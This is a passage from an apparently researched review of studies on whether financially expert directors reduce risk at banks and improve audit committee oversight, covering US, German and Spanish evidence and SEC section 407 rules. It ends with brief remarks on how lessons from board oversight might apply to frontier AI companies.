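If a bank fails, its shareholders may also lose its charter value, which is the value of the future profits that its licence, customers and reputation would produce. This value does not appear in the accounts. If it is *V*, the safe plan is worth 10 + *V*, and the gamble is worth 14 + *V*/2 because the bank survives only half the time. The safe plan is better whenever *V* is more than 8. An expert director loyal to shareholders should therefore restrain risk-taking at a profitable bank with plenty of capital, but might encourage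 it at a weak one.

### Other explanations for the extra risk

The results Minton and colleagues report are consistent with this reasoning, but they do not show that any director actually followed it.

Banks that wanted to take more risk may have recruited financial experts to help them do so, which is another example of the selection problem. Minton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that such banks might have done even worse without the experts. They could not compare each bank with itself over time because the share of experts on most boards changed too little.

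The published article tests and rejects one version of this explanation, in which a powerful chief executive picks a risky strategy and then appoints experts who will approve it. But a bank could still recruit experts to pursue growth without a domineering chief executive, because its shareholders or existing directors may want growth too.

Another possibility is that the experts misjudged the danger. In the numerical example, the director knows that the gamble may fail and accepts it because other people will bear part of the loss. A director who shared the banking industry's confidence in house prices would not have thought they were gambling. This would explain why banks with and without expert boards lent similar amounts against property. If the experts had recognised the danger, one might expect their banks to have lent less against property, or to have deliberately lent more.

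Evidence on whether bank executives knew they were gambling with other people's money is mixed. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010), whose own results come later in this section, cites research by the economists Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and suffered large losses. Executives who knew they were gambling would probably have protected more of their own money. But the paper also cites research showing that top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out large sums in pay and share sales before those firms collapsed. Neither finding concerns independent directors, who had less money at stake and less information.

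Minton and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that experts accept complex investments more readily because they understand them. The community bankers interviewed by Almandoz and Tilcsik were similarly confident in their own background. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, a study of 200 German cooperative banks, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found more risk but no better performance under financially expert boards. They also suspected overconfidence.

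The stronger results at large banks are only weak evidence that directors were exploiting government guarantees for shareholders' benefit. Governments are more likely to rescue a large bank, but "large" here began at about $3 billion in assets, and few banks of that size could count on a special rescue. Deposit insurance also covered small banks.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the experts knowingly gambled on shareholders' behalf, adding more experts would not help unless the bank had more capital or its directors owed duties to people other than shareholders. If the experts shared their industry's mistake, a board would benefit from experts who had learned different assumptions.

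### Risk expertise and the people who measure risk

Studies of risk management rather than finance in general have had more encouraging results, but most of them measure how a bank organises its risk management and provide little evidence about what its directors know.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a Risk Management Index for the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. A high score meant that risk managers had more power and independence. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities issued without government backing and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

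Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, from 2000 to 2008. Higher scores again went with less risk, so lasting differences between banks do not explain the result. In the published article, they extended the period to 1995–2010. Banks with higher scores in one year had lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

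The index includes the experience of directors on the risk committee, but combines it with other features of risk management, such as the standing of the chief risk officer. Its results therefore do not show how much the directors' experience contributed. A bank could score well mainly because its chief risk officer was powerful. Experienced directors and a strong risk officer may also depend on each other, since the officer needs someone on the board who understands the warnings.

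The study by Aebi and colleagues supports the idea that a chief risk officer's access to the board matters. They collected information on 372 US banks in 2006 and measured performance from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits than other banks, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. A chief executive who wants growth may soften an unwelcome warning before directors hear it. However, the researchers had information on reporting lines for at most 86 banks, mostly larger ones.

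Aebi and colleagues also measured the share of directors who had ever been an executive officer of a bank or insurer. This definition is narrower than Minton and colleagues' because it excludes finance chiefs from other industries. Using a broader definition of a finance background made almost no difference to their results. Apart from the reporting line, most of the risk governance measures they tested had no significant relationship with performance in the crisis.

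How a board uses its knowledge may also matter. *Risk governance* (Gontarek and Belghitar, 2018) studied US bank holding companies after regulators had raised their expectations of boards. Banks whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite performed better and had lower tail risk. Well-run banks may have adopted these practices sooner, so the practices may not have caused the better results.

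The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large US banks to have a risk committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that banks forced to create one did not become less risky afterwards. Banks that had set one up voluntarily before the law did have lower risk, especially if the committee had more risk expertise. They counted committee members as risk experts if they had worked with another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had an MBA or a master's degree in finance.

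Among the voluntary adopters, banks with more of these experts on their committees had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken. Among banks that created committees after the law, those with more expertise had higher loan losses and also higher profits. This difference may mean that experts are useful mainly where a board already wants to control risk, or that such boards would control risk without them.

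### Expert directors and bank capital

*Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, a later study by Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, contradicts the finding that banks with more financial experts on their boards hold less capital. In its sample of 572 listed US banks between 2001 and 2014, those with more financial experts among their independent directors aimed for higher capital ratios and rebuilt their capital faster when it was too low.

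The study defined financial experts broadly, as directors with past or present work at a financial company, experience as a finance chief or accountant elsewhere, or a relevant education, such as an MBA, an accounting qualification or a finance degree. It divided the number of experts by the number of independent directors who were not experts, so a board with three experts and six other independent directors would score 0.5.

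Banks do not publish the capital ratio they are aiming for, so Gilani and colleagues estimated it from how their actual ratios moved. Their model assumes that a bank closes part of the gap each year:

change in capital ratio = adjustment speed × (target ratio − last year's ratio).

The capital ratio here is equity divided by total assets, and banks closed an estimated 21.8% of the gap between their actual and target ratios each year. At that rate, a bank with a ratio of 8% and a target of 10% would reach about 8.4% after one year and close about 63% of the gap in four years.

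Replacing two non-experts with two experts was associated with a target ratio about 2.2 percentage points higher, a large increase given that the average target was 10%. This is an estimate of the long-run difference in the bank's ratio if nothing else changed. It comes from dividing the effect on the actual ratio, about 0.5 points, by the adjustment speed, so a small error in the speed would alter it considerably.

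The effect on speed was modest. At banks below their target, the same replacement raised the share of the gap closed each year by about 1.6 percentage points, which would cut the time needed to close half the gap from about 2.8 years to 2.6. Experts did not significantly change the speed at banks above their target.

Gilani and colleagues also found that when capital was too low, banks with more experts tended to issue new shares and sell securities. Existing shareholders usually dislike new share issues because part of the benefit goes to creditors, so this does not look like gambling at creditors' expense. The link between experts and higher capital targets was stronger when supervisors watched the bank more closely, and when the experts currently worked in finance or sat on other financial companies' boards. A bank failure could damage these experts' careers elsewhere, which may have made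 them more careful.

To reduce, though not eliminate, the selection problem, Gilani and colleagues used an instrumental variable, the average share of financial experts on the boards of non-financial companies in the same state, which indicates how easy such people are to recruit locally. The results held. They also compared 32 banks that had a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act. Capital targets rose more at the 21 banks that appointed a new financial expert after the law than at the 11 that did not. This is weaker evidence than a true experiment because the law applied to all 32 banks and each decided whether to appoint someone new.

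Gilani and colleagues obtained similar results when they analysed the years before the crisis separately and when they used the Tier 1 capital ratio, so the longer period and different capital ratio do not fully explain the conflict with Minton and colleagues. Gilani and colleagues used a broader definition of expertise and more banks. They also relied partly on how each bank's capital changed over time, whereas Minton and colleagues compared large banks with one another in 2006. Both findings could hold if banks with little capital tended to have more experts and those experts then pushed them to build it up. A comparison at a single date would then make the experts appear responsible for a weakness they were helping to repair. This explanation would not account for why large banks with more experts lost more in the crisis.

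## Bank board competence in Europe and in later bank failures

European research on the same crisis is more favorable to expert directors than American research is. In Germany, in Spain and across a sample of 17 countries, banks did better when their board members had worked in banking or financial markets. But many of the European directors without that experience were politicians at state-owned or politically influenced banks, so it is hard to separate the effects of not knowing finance from those of political control.

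### German supervisory boards

German taxpayers had to rescue four banks that the state wholly or partly owned: WestLB, IKB, Sachsen LB and Bayern LB. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) asked whether weak boards were to blame. They collected biographies of the 593 people who, in January 2008, sat on the supervisory boards of the 29 German banks with assets above €40 billion. Thirteen of these banks were state-owned, and most of those were Landesbanken, regional banks that were founded to finance local development and had grown into international lenders.

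Each board member could earn up to 14 points, one for every "yes" in three groups of questions:

- **Education (3 points):** a degree in business or economics, an MBA, a doctorate in business or economics.
- **Finance experience (6 points):** any work in a bank, work in trading or investment, such work since 1990, such work at the same bank, such work in US markets, and in US markets since 1990.
- **Management experience (5 points):** consulting, any executive job, a top finance job, a top finance job at the same bank, seats on several boards.

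A board's score was the average of its members' scores. The finance questions overlap, so people with one kind of career score far higher than others. Someone who traded bonds for a New York bank in the 1990s would get five of the six points, while the retired head of a local savings bank might get one.

German law also reserves a third or half of the seats for employee representatives, whose biographies are often hard to find. Hau and Thum therefore focused on the members who represented the owners.

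| Owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |
| Had held a top finance job | 34% | 12% |
| Were politicians or senior officials | 6% | 48% |
| Average finance score (out of 6) | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The politicians and officials were about as likely as the other representatives to have a business or economics degree, but only 3% had worked in financial markets, compared with 27% of the others.

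Hau and Thum could add up losses and write-downs for 25 of the banks, from the start of 2007 to September 2008. The state-owned banks lost an average of 1.7% of their assets and the private banks 0.4%. Much of this gap is due to IKB, which lost more than 10% of its assets. Hau and Thum classed IKB as state-owned because its largest shareholder was a state-owned bank, KfW. Without IKB, the state-owned average falls to 0.9%, still about twice the private figure.

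Banks with more finance experience on their boards lost less. Education, management experience and the total score had no statistically significant relationship with losses. For finance experience, the estimated equation was

log(losses ÷ assets) = constant − 1.083 × board's finance experience,

where finance experience is also on a logarithmic scale and has a standard deviation of 0.428. A board one standard deviation more experienced than another would therefore have a loss ratio lower by 0.46 on the logarithmic scale. Hau and Thum describe this as a 46% reduction, but converting it back from logarithms gives about 37%. That is still a large difference, though it rests on 25 banks.

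### Did the boards cause the losses?

A reckless chief executive might have directors appointed who ask few questions. Weak boards would then be correlated with heavy losses even if no board could have prevented the losses. To rule this out, Hau and Thum used state ownership and the share of political appointees on the board as instrumental variables, on the grounds that a chief executive controls neither, and found similar results.

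This answers the objection about reckless chief executives, but it assumes that state ownership affected losses only through the board's competence. That may not hold, because the state-owned banks earned about €40,000 per employee in operating profit from 1998 to 2006, compared with €200,000 at the private banks, and low profits may have led them to make riskier investments. Hau and Thum accept this possibility but suggest that the low profits themselves came from weak boards choosing weak managers. The banks may instead have lacked a profitable business.

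The state also guaranteed the Landesbanken's debts, and a transitional arrangement kept the guarantee for money borrowed up to 2005. Hau and Thum reject the idea that the guarantee encouraged excessive borrowing, because state-owned banks had less debt relative to equity than private ones. However, a bank's debt ratio does not measure how risky its investments are.

The regressions of losses on board scores adjust for a bank's size, debt and executive pay, but not for its ownership, so they may partly reflect the difference between private and state-owned banks. Comparing only private banks would avoid this problem, but Hau and Thum had loss figures for just 13 of them. They also recorded board membership in January 2008, a year into the period over which they counted losses and after the banks had bought many of the securities that caused them.

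Even if the boards did reduce losses, they may not have done so through risk oversight. Hau and Thum report that German supervisory boards typically do not scrutinise investment strategy. A competent board might have reduced losses mainly by choosing better executives.

### The same banks in 2023

Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, scored the boards again with the same 14 questions. Closures and mergers had reduced the 29 banks to 17. Most of the remaining banks scored only slightly higher than in 2008, although German law by then required boards to have the necessary knowledge. The banks with the most financial market experience in 2008 generally still had the most in 2023, and public banks remained far behind private ones.

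The update does not compare the new scores with any losses. Instead, Hau and colleagues cite as support a table of later research from Europe, Asia, Africa and North America, most of which they say found a significant link between competence and performance. But in one of the listed studies, of 20 Chinese banks, financial market experience was associated with higher profits, while education and management experience were associated with lower ones. The table also leaves out the study by Minton and colleagues, the best-known contrary result.

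Many of the studies in the table measure returns on assets or equity, often in ordinary years. A bank can raise those returns by taking more risk, so they are a poor guide to how well its board controls risk.

Hau and colleagues consider a causal link very plausible because they see no reason why successful banks would pay for competent boards that contributed nothing. But successful banks may find it easier to attract sought-after directors, in which case their boards' competence would be at least partly a result of their success.

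### Spanish savings banks

Political parties also played a role on the boards of Spain's savings banks, the cajas, whose results in the crisis varied widely. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, found that loans performed significantly worse at cajas whose chair had no banking experience, had no postgraduate education or had previously been a political appointee.

These traits probably overlapped, since a career in politics leaves less time to work in a bank. Spain had only a few dozen cajas, too few to separate the effects of the three traits with much confidence.

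The composition of the whole board seems to have mattered less. In a 2009 version of the study, Cuñat and Garicano reported that neither the rules for appointing the board nor the parties' role in it was closely related to the mix of loans a caja held at the peak of the crisis. This finding concerns the mix of loans rather than how many went bad, so it does not contradict the result for chairs. It suggests that averaging across all board members, as Hau and Thum did, can miss the chair's influence.

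Spain reformed the governance of the cajas in 2010. According to LSE, where both researchers worked, a senior Spanish official said their findings contributed to the move towards more professional and independent boards.

### Listed banks in 17 European countries

Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues, in *Supervisory Boards, Financial Crisis and Bank Performance* (2017), studied 72 listed banks. They measured the average number of years each board's supervisory directors had worked in banking (the mean was 12.8), although they describe the better performers as having more banking experts. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the banks' shares lost 64.5% on average, and banks with more experienced boards lost less.

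Fernandes and colleagues measured the boards at the end of 2006, before the crisis, and found that they had barely changed since 2005, so banks' anticipation of the crisis evidently does not explain why some had experienced directors. But cautious banks could have preferred experienced directors all along, so the selection problem remains.

The statistical model is fragile. Its fullest version uses 54 banks to estimate the effects of 17 variables, plus a separate adjustment for each country. A model with so many adjustments and so few banks can fit the data almost perfectly by chance, and this one explains 99% of the variation in returns. The estimated effect of having women on the board changes from negative to positive when the model includes the other board characteristics.

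The size of the estimate for experience is also hard to believe. If the regressions use percentage points, as the paper's summary of returns does, one more year of average experience improved a bank's return by about 14 points. An increase of one standard deviation, 6.5 years, would then improve it by about 90 points, although the standard deviation of returns was only 21. The direction of the result, at least, held when Fernandes and colleagues defined the crisis as January 2007 to September 2008.

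### How few bank directors have worked in a bank

Few outside directors of banks are former bankers. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) traced the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks in about 90 countries from 2000 to 2020. They counted an outside director as having banking experience if the director had previously been a manager or executive at any bank. The median share of outside directors with such experience was 14%. In 2020 the average share was 17% at US banks and 24% elsewhere.

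National rules and customs do little to explain which bank boards have more banking experience. In 2019, a bank's country accounted for 48% of the variation in board independence but only 9% of the variation in banking experience. A bank's size, profitability, debt and market valuation accounted for about another 3%. Larger banks tended to have more former bankers on their boards.

Most of the differences are specific to individual banks and tend to persist. Over the whole period, a model that used country, year and the bank's financial characteristics explained 15% of the variation in experience. Replacing country with the individual bank raised this to 56%. The stable ranking of German banks between 2008 and 2023 fits this pattern.

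A shortage of candidates may be part of the reason. Directors with banking experience hold more seats on bank boards than other directors do, which suggests that banks compete for them. Competition law also makes it difficult for a director to serve two rival banks. Regulators have pressed harder for independence than for experience.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that less profitable banks tended to have more former bankers on their boards, though the relationship was weak. This may be another case of the selection problem, with struggling banks looking for experienced directors.

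### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two well-known banks failed in 2023, and critics of both pointed to directors who had not been bankers. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, stated in his introduction to its review of Silicon Valley Bank that the bank's board had "failed to oversee senior leadership and hold them accountable". That finding does not establish whether the directors failed to understand the risks or understood them and kept quiet.

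Ferreira and colleagues cite several commentators who made the more specific claim that the bank mismanaged its risks because its directors lacked banking expertise. Critics had said the same of Lehman Brothers, where only one director in 2007 had worked in banking and others came from theatre and broadcasting.

Hau and colleagues base their account of Credit Suisse on a book by the Swiss financial journalist Dirk Schütz, published in the year the bank failed. Schütz criticised the bank's 2015 board appointments, which made the head of the drug company Roche vice chairman, and mocked the choice of an expert on self-driving cars as a director. He also accused FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, of approving the appointments without proper scrutiny. Hau and colleagues conclude that the bank's downfall shows how board competence determines long-term risk.

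A journalist made this judgment in hindsight about appointments that came eight years before the failure. It does not show which decisions a more expert board would have changed.

Anyone who examines a failed bank's board is also likely to find inexperienced directors, whether or not they caused the failure. In half of the yearly observations collected by Ferreira and colleagues, no more than 14% of a bank's outside directors had banking experience, and most of those banks did not fail. A fairer test would take all large banks in 2015 and compare how often those with more and less experienced boards failed by 2023, though there would be few failures to compare.

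### Why the European results are kinder to expertise

The available figures count against one possible explanation, that European boards started with so little expertise that even a small amount helped. In Hau and Thum's study, 14% of the owners' representatives at state-owned banks had worked in a bank. Ferreira and colleagues' data imply averages of about 15% at listed US banks in 2006 and about 35% at listed German ones. The US figure counts only former managers and executives, so it would be somewhat higher under the German definition, but bankers were clearly a minority on US boards.

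An earlier version of the study (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and Metzger, 2011) also put US banks at 17% in 2005 and banks elsewhere at about 37%. If expertise helped most where it was scarcest, its benefits should have been easy to see in the United States. But Minton and colleagues found that financial experts there were associated with more risk.

The studies also measured harm differently. Hau and Thum counted losses in banks' accounts, while Minton and colleagues used share prices and capital ratios. This can explain only part of the disagreement, because Fernandes and colleagues also used share returns and still found that experience helped. The definition of expertise may matter more. Fernandes and colleagues, like Fernandes and Fich, counted years in the industry, whereas Minton and colleagues counted any background in finance. According to Hau and colleagues, a later version of Fernandes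 and Fich's work found clear benefits only from "internal" financial experience, apparently meaning experience at the bank itself.

Political appointees are harder to assess because the German data cannot easily show whether the state-owned banks suffered because these members knew little about finance or because they had other priorities, such as supporting the regional economy. Hau and Thum argue that such priorities would have led the banks to lend locally and protect jobs rather than buy American mortgage securities. This is a reasonable argument for blaming ignorance, but a politician who wanted a bank to pay for local projects might also have welcomed the profits those securities seemed to offer.

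State ownership also changes what a competent director should want. In the earlier example of a bank choosing between a safe plan and a gamble, ordinary shareholders preferred the gamble. A government that owns the bank and guarantees its deposits must cover any shortfall, so it would gain 28 if the gamble succeeded and lose 12 if it failed. Its average gain would be 8, less than the 10 from the safe plan.

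An expert acting in the owner's interest would therefore reject the gamble at a state-owned bank but might support it at a thinly capitalised private one. This could reconcile the German results with those of Minton and colleagues. If this explanation is correct, expertise should have reduced losses more at state-owned banks than at private ones, but Hau and Thum's sample of 25 banks is too small to test that reliably.

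## Accounting experts on audit committees

Studies of banks disagree partly because there is no agreed standard for how much risk a board should have allowed. An audit committee has the narrower job of checking that the company's accounts follow written rules, and the company may have to correct any errors publicly. This makes it easier to test whether an expert on the committee helps. Most studies link financial expertise on audit committees to better accounts, but the specific advantage of accountants became hard to detect after a US law encouraged companies to appoint them.

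### Section 407 and its definition of an expert

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 407 of the Act does not oblige a company to have an expert. A company must disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one audit committee financial expert and, if not, explain why. When the SEC (2003) turned section 407 into a detailed rule, it also required companies to name the expert and disclose whether that person is independent of management. Under the SEC's definition, an expert has all five of these attributes:

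- An understanding of financial statements and of generally accepted accounting principles, the rules for preparing them.
- The ability to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves, which are the figures that depend most on managers' judgment.
- Experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do so.
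- An understanding of the internal controls that keep financial reports accurate.
- An understanding of what an audit committee does.

Some commenters on the draft rule wanted committee members to be able to qualify jointly as the expert. The SEC refused because the Act refers to "at least one member" who is an expert.

The SEC first proposed a narrower definition that required direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts, and this was the most controversial part of the draft. Small companies expected to struggle to find anyone who qualified, and some commenters feared that the only people who understood an insurer's reserves would have ties to its competitors. The SEC broadened the definition, reasoning that investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts also read accounts closely and sceptically. A chief executive can now qualify by supervising finance staff, but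 only if they took a real part in the accounting work. The magazine CFO observed that the final wording could cover the investor Warren Buffett, along with almost anyone else who had ever handled a financial statement.

The SEC also conceded that "financial expert" was a misleading label, since finance includes valuation, raising capital and analysing risk. It added the words "audit committee" to show that the test was mainly about accounting. A bank's audit committee financial expert may therefore know little about how much risk the bank should take. (The rule also contains a safe harbour, so that being named as the expert does not increase a director's legal liability.)

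Companies responded quickly. According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), 91% of S&P 500 boards identified at least one financial expert in 2004, up from 21% in 2003. Some of the increase must have come from labelling existing directors as experts, but nearly half of the experts new to audit committees in 2004 were also new to the board.

Because the broad definition gave a retired auditor and a retired chief executive the same title, later researchers used directors' biographies to sort the experts into three types. Accounting experts have worked as auditors, chief financial officers or controllers. Finance experts have analysed accounts, for example as investment bankers. Supervisory experts have overseen the people who prepare accounts, usually as chief executives. Much of the research is about whether the SEC was right to accept all three.

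### Share prices and restatements

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied how investors reacted when companies announced 702 new outside directors for their audit committees, before the Act took effect. They measured share returns over three days, adjusted for market movements. Prices rose when the new director was an accounting expert, but there was no clear change for other financial experts. DeFond and colleagues concluded that expertise improves governance only when both the expert and the company have characteristics that allow them to use it well.

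*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found, in 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, that share prices rose when new members had financial expertise. These companies chose to publicise the appointments, probably when they expected investors to approve. In both studies, investors were predicting that an expert would be useful, and they could have been wrong.

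Restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published, provide more direct evidence. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, a draft of an article published in 2005, identified 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001. They paired each one with a company of similar market value that was in the same industry and had not recently restated. They counted an independent director as an expert if the director was a certified accountant or chartered financial analyst, or had worked in corporate financial management, for example as a finance chief or treasurer.

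| | Companies that restated | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors as a share of the board | 69% | 68% |
| Independent directors as a share of the audit committee | 94% | 94% |
| Had an independent expert on the board | 18% | 44% |
| Had an independent expert on the audit committee | 15% | 33% |
| Paid their auditor over $1 million for other work | 30% | 27% |
| Used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor | 13% | 17% |

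Expertise was the only characteristic in the table that clearly differed between the two groups. After adjustment for size and profitability, having an expert on the audit committee lowered the probability of a restatement by 0.22. If one of two otherwise identical companies has restated, each has a 50% chance of being the one that did. If only one of them has an expert on its audit committee, its estimated chance falls to 28%. The 0.22 therefore does not mean that 22 fewer companies in every hundred would restate. Because restatements are rare, the estimate implies that companies with an expert restated at roughly two-fifths (28 ÷ 72) of the rate of companies without one.

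Agrawal and Chadha had considered two reasons why expertise might not help. Audit committees typically met only two or three times a year, perhaps too rarely for even an expert to find a problem. Having an expert might also make the other members less vigilant, which Nili and Shapira's interviewees also worried about with cybersecurity specialists. If either effect existed, it was not strong enough to cancel the benefit.

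A company without restatements might have accurate accounts or undiscovered errors. Agrawal and Chadha doubted that independent experts would help hide errors, since these experts had little to gain from a cover-up and could lose their reputations. An expert good at finding old errors would cause more restatements, which would make expertise look less useful than it is.

Accounting experts may also matter after a company discloses an error. Das, Gong and Li (2022) examined share prices, SEC enforcement and top executive departures after restatements, and found that accounting experts on the audit committee moderated the consequences.

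### Earnings quality and the mix of experts

Most companies do not restate their accounts in a given year, so researchers also examine the quality of ordinary accounts. A common measure uses accruals, the entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. Suppose a company records $10 million of sales in December and expects customers to pay in March. If only $7 million arrives, the December profit was $3 million too high. Accruals quality is high when accruals closely match earlier or later cash payments. Poor quality may come from manipulation, honest mistakes or an unpredictable business.

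Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010), in *The association between accruals quality and the characteristics of accounting experts*, tested, on data from after the Act, which combinations of experts were associated with better accruals. Finance experts complemented accounting experts, apparently because they knew the business and its industry. In the example, the accountant would know the rule for recording a sale, and the finance expert might know that customers in that industry often fail to pay. Supervisory experts did not add to the work of either group. These results support the SEC's decision to admit financial analysts and bankers more strongly than its decision to admit chief executives.

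### Whether managers listen to the expert

Finding an error does little good if managers refuse to correct it. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) gives the example of Waste Management, a US rubbish-collection company. Its auditors found many misstatements in the accounts but could not persuade the executives to fix them.

Badolato and colleagues argue that an audit committee needs status as well as expertise. Managers who respect its members will expect them to notice manipulation and not to back down in a dispute. Members with high status also have more reputation to lose. The researchers compared each committee with the company's chief executive and finance chief on three measures: seats on other listed companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high relative status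 if its advantage over the executives was above the median on all three.

Their sample contained 29,074 annual observations of US companies from 2001 to 2008, compared with 770 in the study by Dhaliwal and colleagues. They looked for accounting irregularities, meaning alleged violations that led to a settled shareholder lawsuit or to a government enforcement action for intentional misconduct. Irregularities affected 2.8% of the observations. Financial expertise alone had no significant relationship with irregularities, and was associated with fewer of them only when the committee also had high relative status.

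Badolato and colleagues report that high status lowered the probability of an irregularity by 0.5 percentage points, but this figure describes an unusual committee. It comes from adding two estimates, which together imply

effect of high status (in percentage points) = 2.1 − 2.6 × share of experts on the committee.

The result is a reduction of 0.5 points only if every member is an expert. The average share of experts was between 49% and 60%, and at 60% the formula gives an increase of about 0.5 points. The formula is only an approximation, and in a smaller sample of mostly larger companies the reported reduction was 1.3 points. The study supports the claim that expertise works differently on high-status committees more strongly than the claim that status alone prevents fraud.

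Status had no such effect on restatements caused by honest mistakes. This fits the explanation, because managers have less reason to resist correcting an error they did not intend.

Unlike the earlier studies, this one found that supervisory experts were associated with fewer irregularities on high-status committees, while accounting experts were not. Supervisory experts such as former chief executives may find it easier to confront a serving chief executive. Accounting experts tended to lower a committee's status, and average status fell over the period as their numbers grew. Badolato and colleagues therefore suggest that pressure to appoint financial experts may have weakened some committees.

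Their measure of status is open to question. It treats additional board seats as a sign of influence, but those seats also take up time, and Hambrick and colleagues' model counts having enough time as a separate requirement for good monitoring. A retired audit partner with one seat and no elite degree could also command great respect from a finance chief, but the measure would not capture this.

### Do good companies simply appoint experts?

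Well-run companies may both keep accurate accounts and attract good accountants, which is another form of the selection problem. Agrawal and Chadha found almost no correlation between a company's profitability over the previous three years and whether it had an expert. But profitability is a poor measure of how honest or careful a company's managers are.

Badolato and colleagues found that when audit committee members changed, companies whose accounts already looked riskier tended to gain more expertise. If experts often joined riskier companies, simple comparisons would understate their benefit. The researchers also checked whether high-status directors avoided risky companies, and found no significant relationship between changes in a committee's relative status and the company's earlier risk of an irregularity.

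The Act provides another test, because it led many companies to appoint experts they might not have chosen otherwise. Szerwo (2017), in *Audit Committee Expertise*, found that accounting experts made up 19.5% of audit committee members in 2002 and 36.7% in 2014. Szerwo then used 24,163 annual observations from 2006 to 2014 to compare accounting experts with other financial experts on serious restatements, accruals quality and material weaknesses (serious flaws in the controls over a company's accounts).

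Both groups were associated with better accruals quality and fewer material weaknesses, but neither was associated with fewer restatements. The two groups did not differ significantly. Even former partners of audit firms, who have some of the deepest accounting knowledge available, did no better than other financial experts. These findings weaken the case for restricting the definition to accountants, which several people urged when the SEC asked for comments in 2015.

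One possible explanation is that the Act's other reforms had made accountants on the committee redundant. The Act had created a new regulator for auditors and required auditors to test many companies' internal controls. Szerwo tested this explanation by dividing the experts by when they first joined the audit committee of any US listed company. Former audit partners first appointed before the Act were associated with better results on all three measures, while those first appointed later were not. The reforms had evidently not made all of the experts redundant.

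The association also appeared at companies that recruited these earlier partners after the Act, so it seems to depend on the partners rather than on the companies that first chose them. Companies with better accounts were no more likely to appoint a former audit partner the following year. Szerwo concludes that the rule diluted the benefit of expertise by bringing in directors who monitored less effectively. However, the earlier partners had served on audit committees for longer, and companies had continued to choose them. Their extra experience could explain the difference just as well.

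The effects of the rule change are hard to isolate because section 407 applied to nearly all listed companies and let them decide whom to appoint. Its results nevertheless resemble those of the Dodd-Frank Act, under which banks forced to create risk committees did not become less risky. In both cases, companies that acted after a law did not reliably see the benefits found at companies that had acted voluntarily.

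Accountants may still have an advantage in especially technical work. In a dissertation on takeovers, Tom Adams (2016) linked accounting expertise on the buyer's audit committee to fewer restatements and more timely write-downs of goodwill, the part of the price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. The accounting rules for takeovers are complicated, but an expert can check whether the company has followed them.

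In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting "non-accelerated filers" omit the financial expert disclosure in their first year, according to Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) explains that this category would include every newly listed company for five years. A frontier AI company of any size could therefore use the exemption if it went public.

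### Risks without a restatement

Accounting expertise is easier to use, and to study, than most other kinds. Directors can apply written rules, an outside auditor checks the work, and a shortage of cash often exposes false profits eventually. When a company restates its earnings, anyone can see which years were wrong and who sat on the audit committee. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* found that directors of companies that had overstated earnings later lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards, and audit committee members lost more.

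A board that sets a bank's risk appetite gets much less feedback. If it allows too much property lending and house prices happen to rise, no one later publishes a correction saying that the limit was too high. A frontier AI company might wrongly decide that a model is below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. The mistake may never be discovered if nobody misuses the model, and if somebody does, the harm could be the first sign of it. Experts in these fields have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, and companies have less evidence for telling good experts from bad ones.

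The findings about status are more likely to apply outside accounting, because they concern managers' reasons for resisting bad news. Status may matter even more where there is no agreed standard. An accountant can point to the rule that a finance chief has broken, but a safety expert who thinks a product needs another month of testing often has to argue from judgment.

The reporting of material weaknesses offers a partial model for other risks. An auditor can report that a company's controls are inadequate before anyone has found an error in the accounts. Outside inspectors could test a company's safety controls in the same way, and directors and researchers could learn from the results before an accident. The inspectors would first need a written standard for adequate controls.

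## The trade-off between independence and inside knowledge

Directors who are also executives know the business well, but their careers depend on the chief executive. Independent directors can oppose the chief executive more freely, but they know less about the company and rely on executives for information. Even an accounting expert on an audit committee works from figures that managers prepared. Economic models suggest that making a board more independent can therefore leave it worse informed, and there is some evidence that outside directors do harm at companies that are hard for outsiders to understand.

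### Why a chief executive may tell a tough board less

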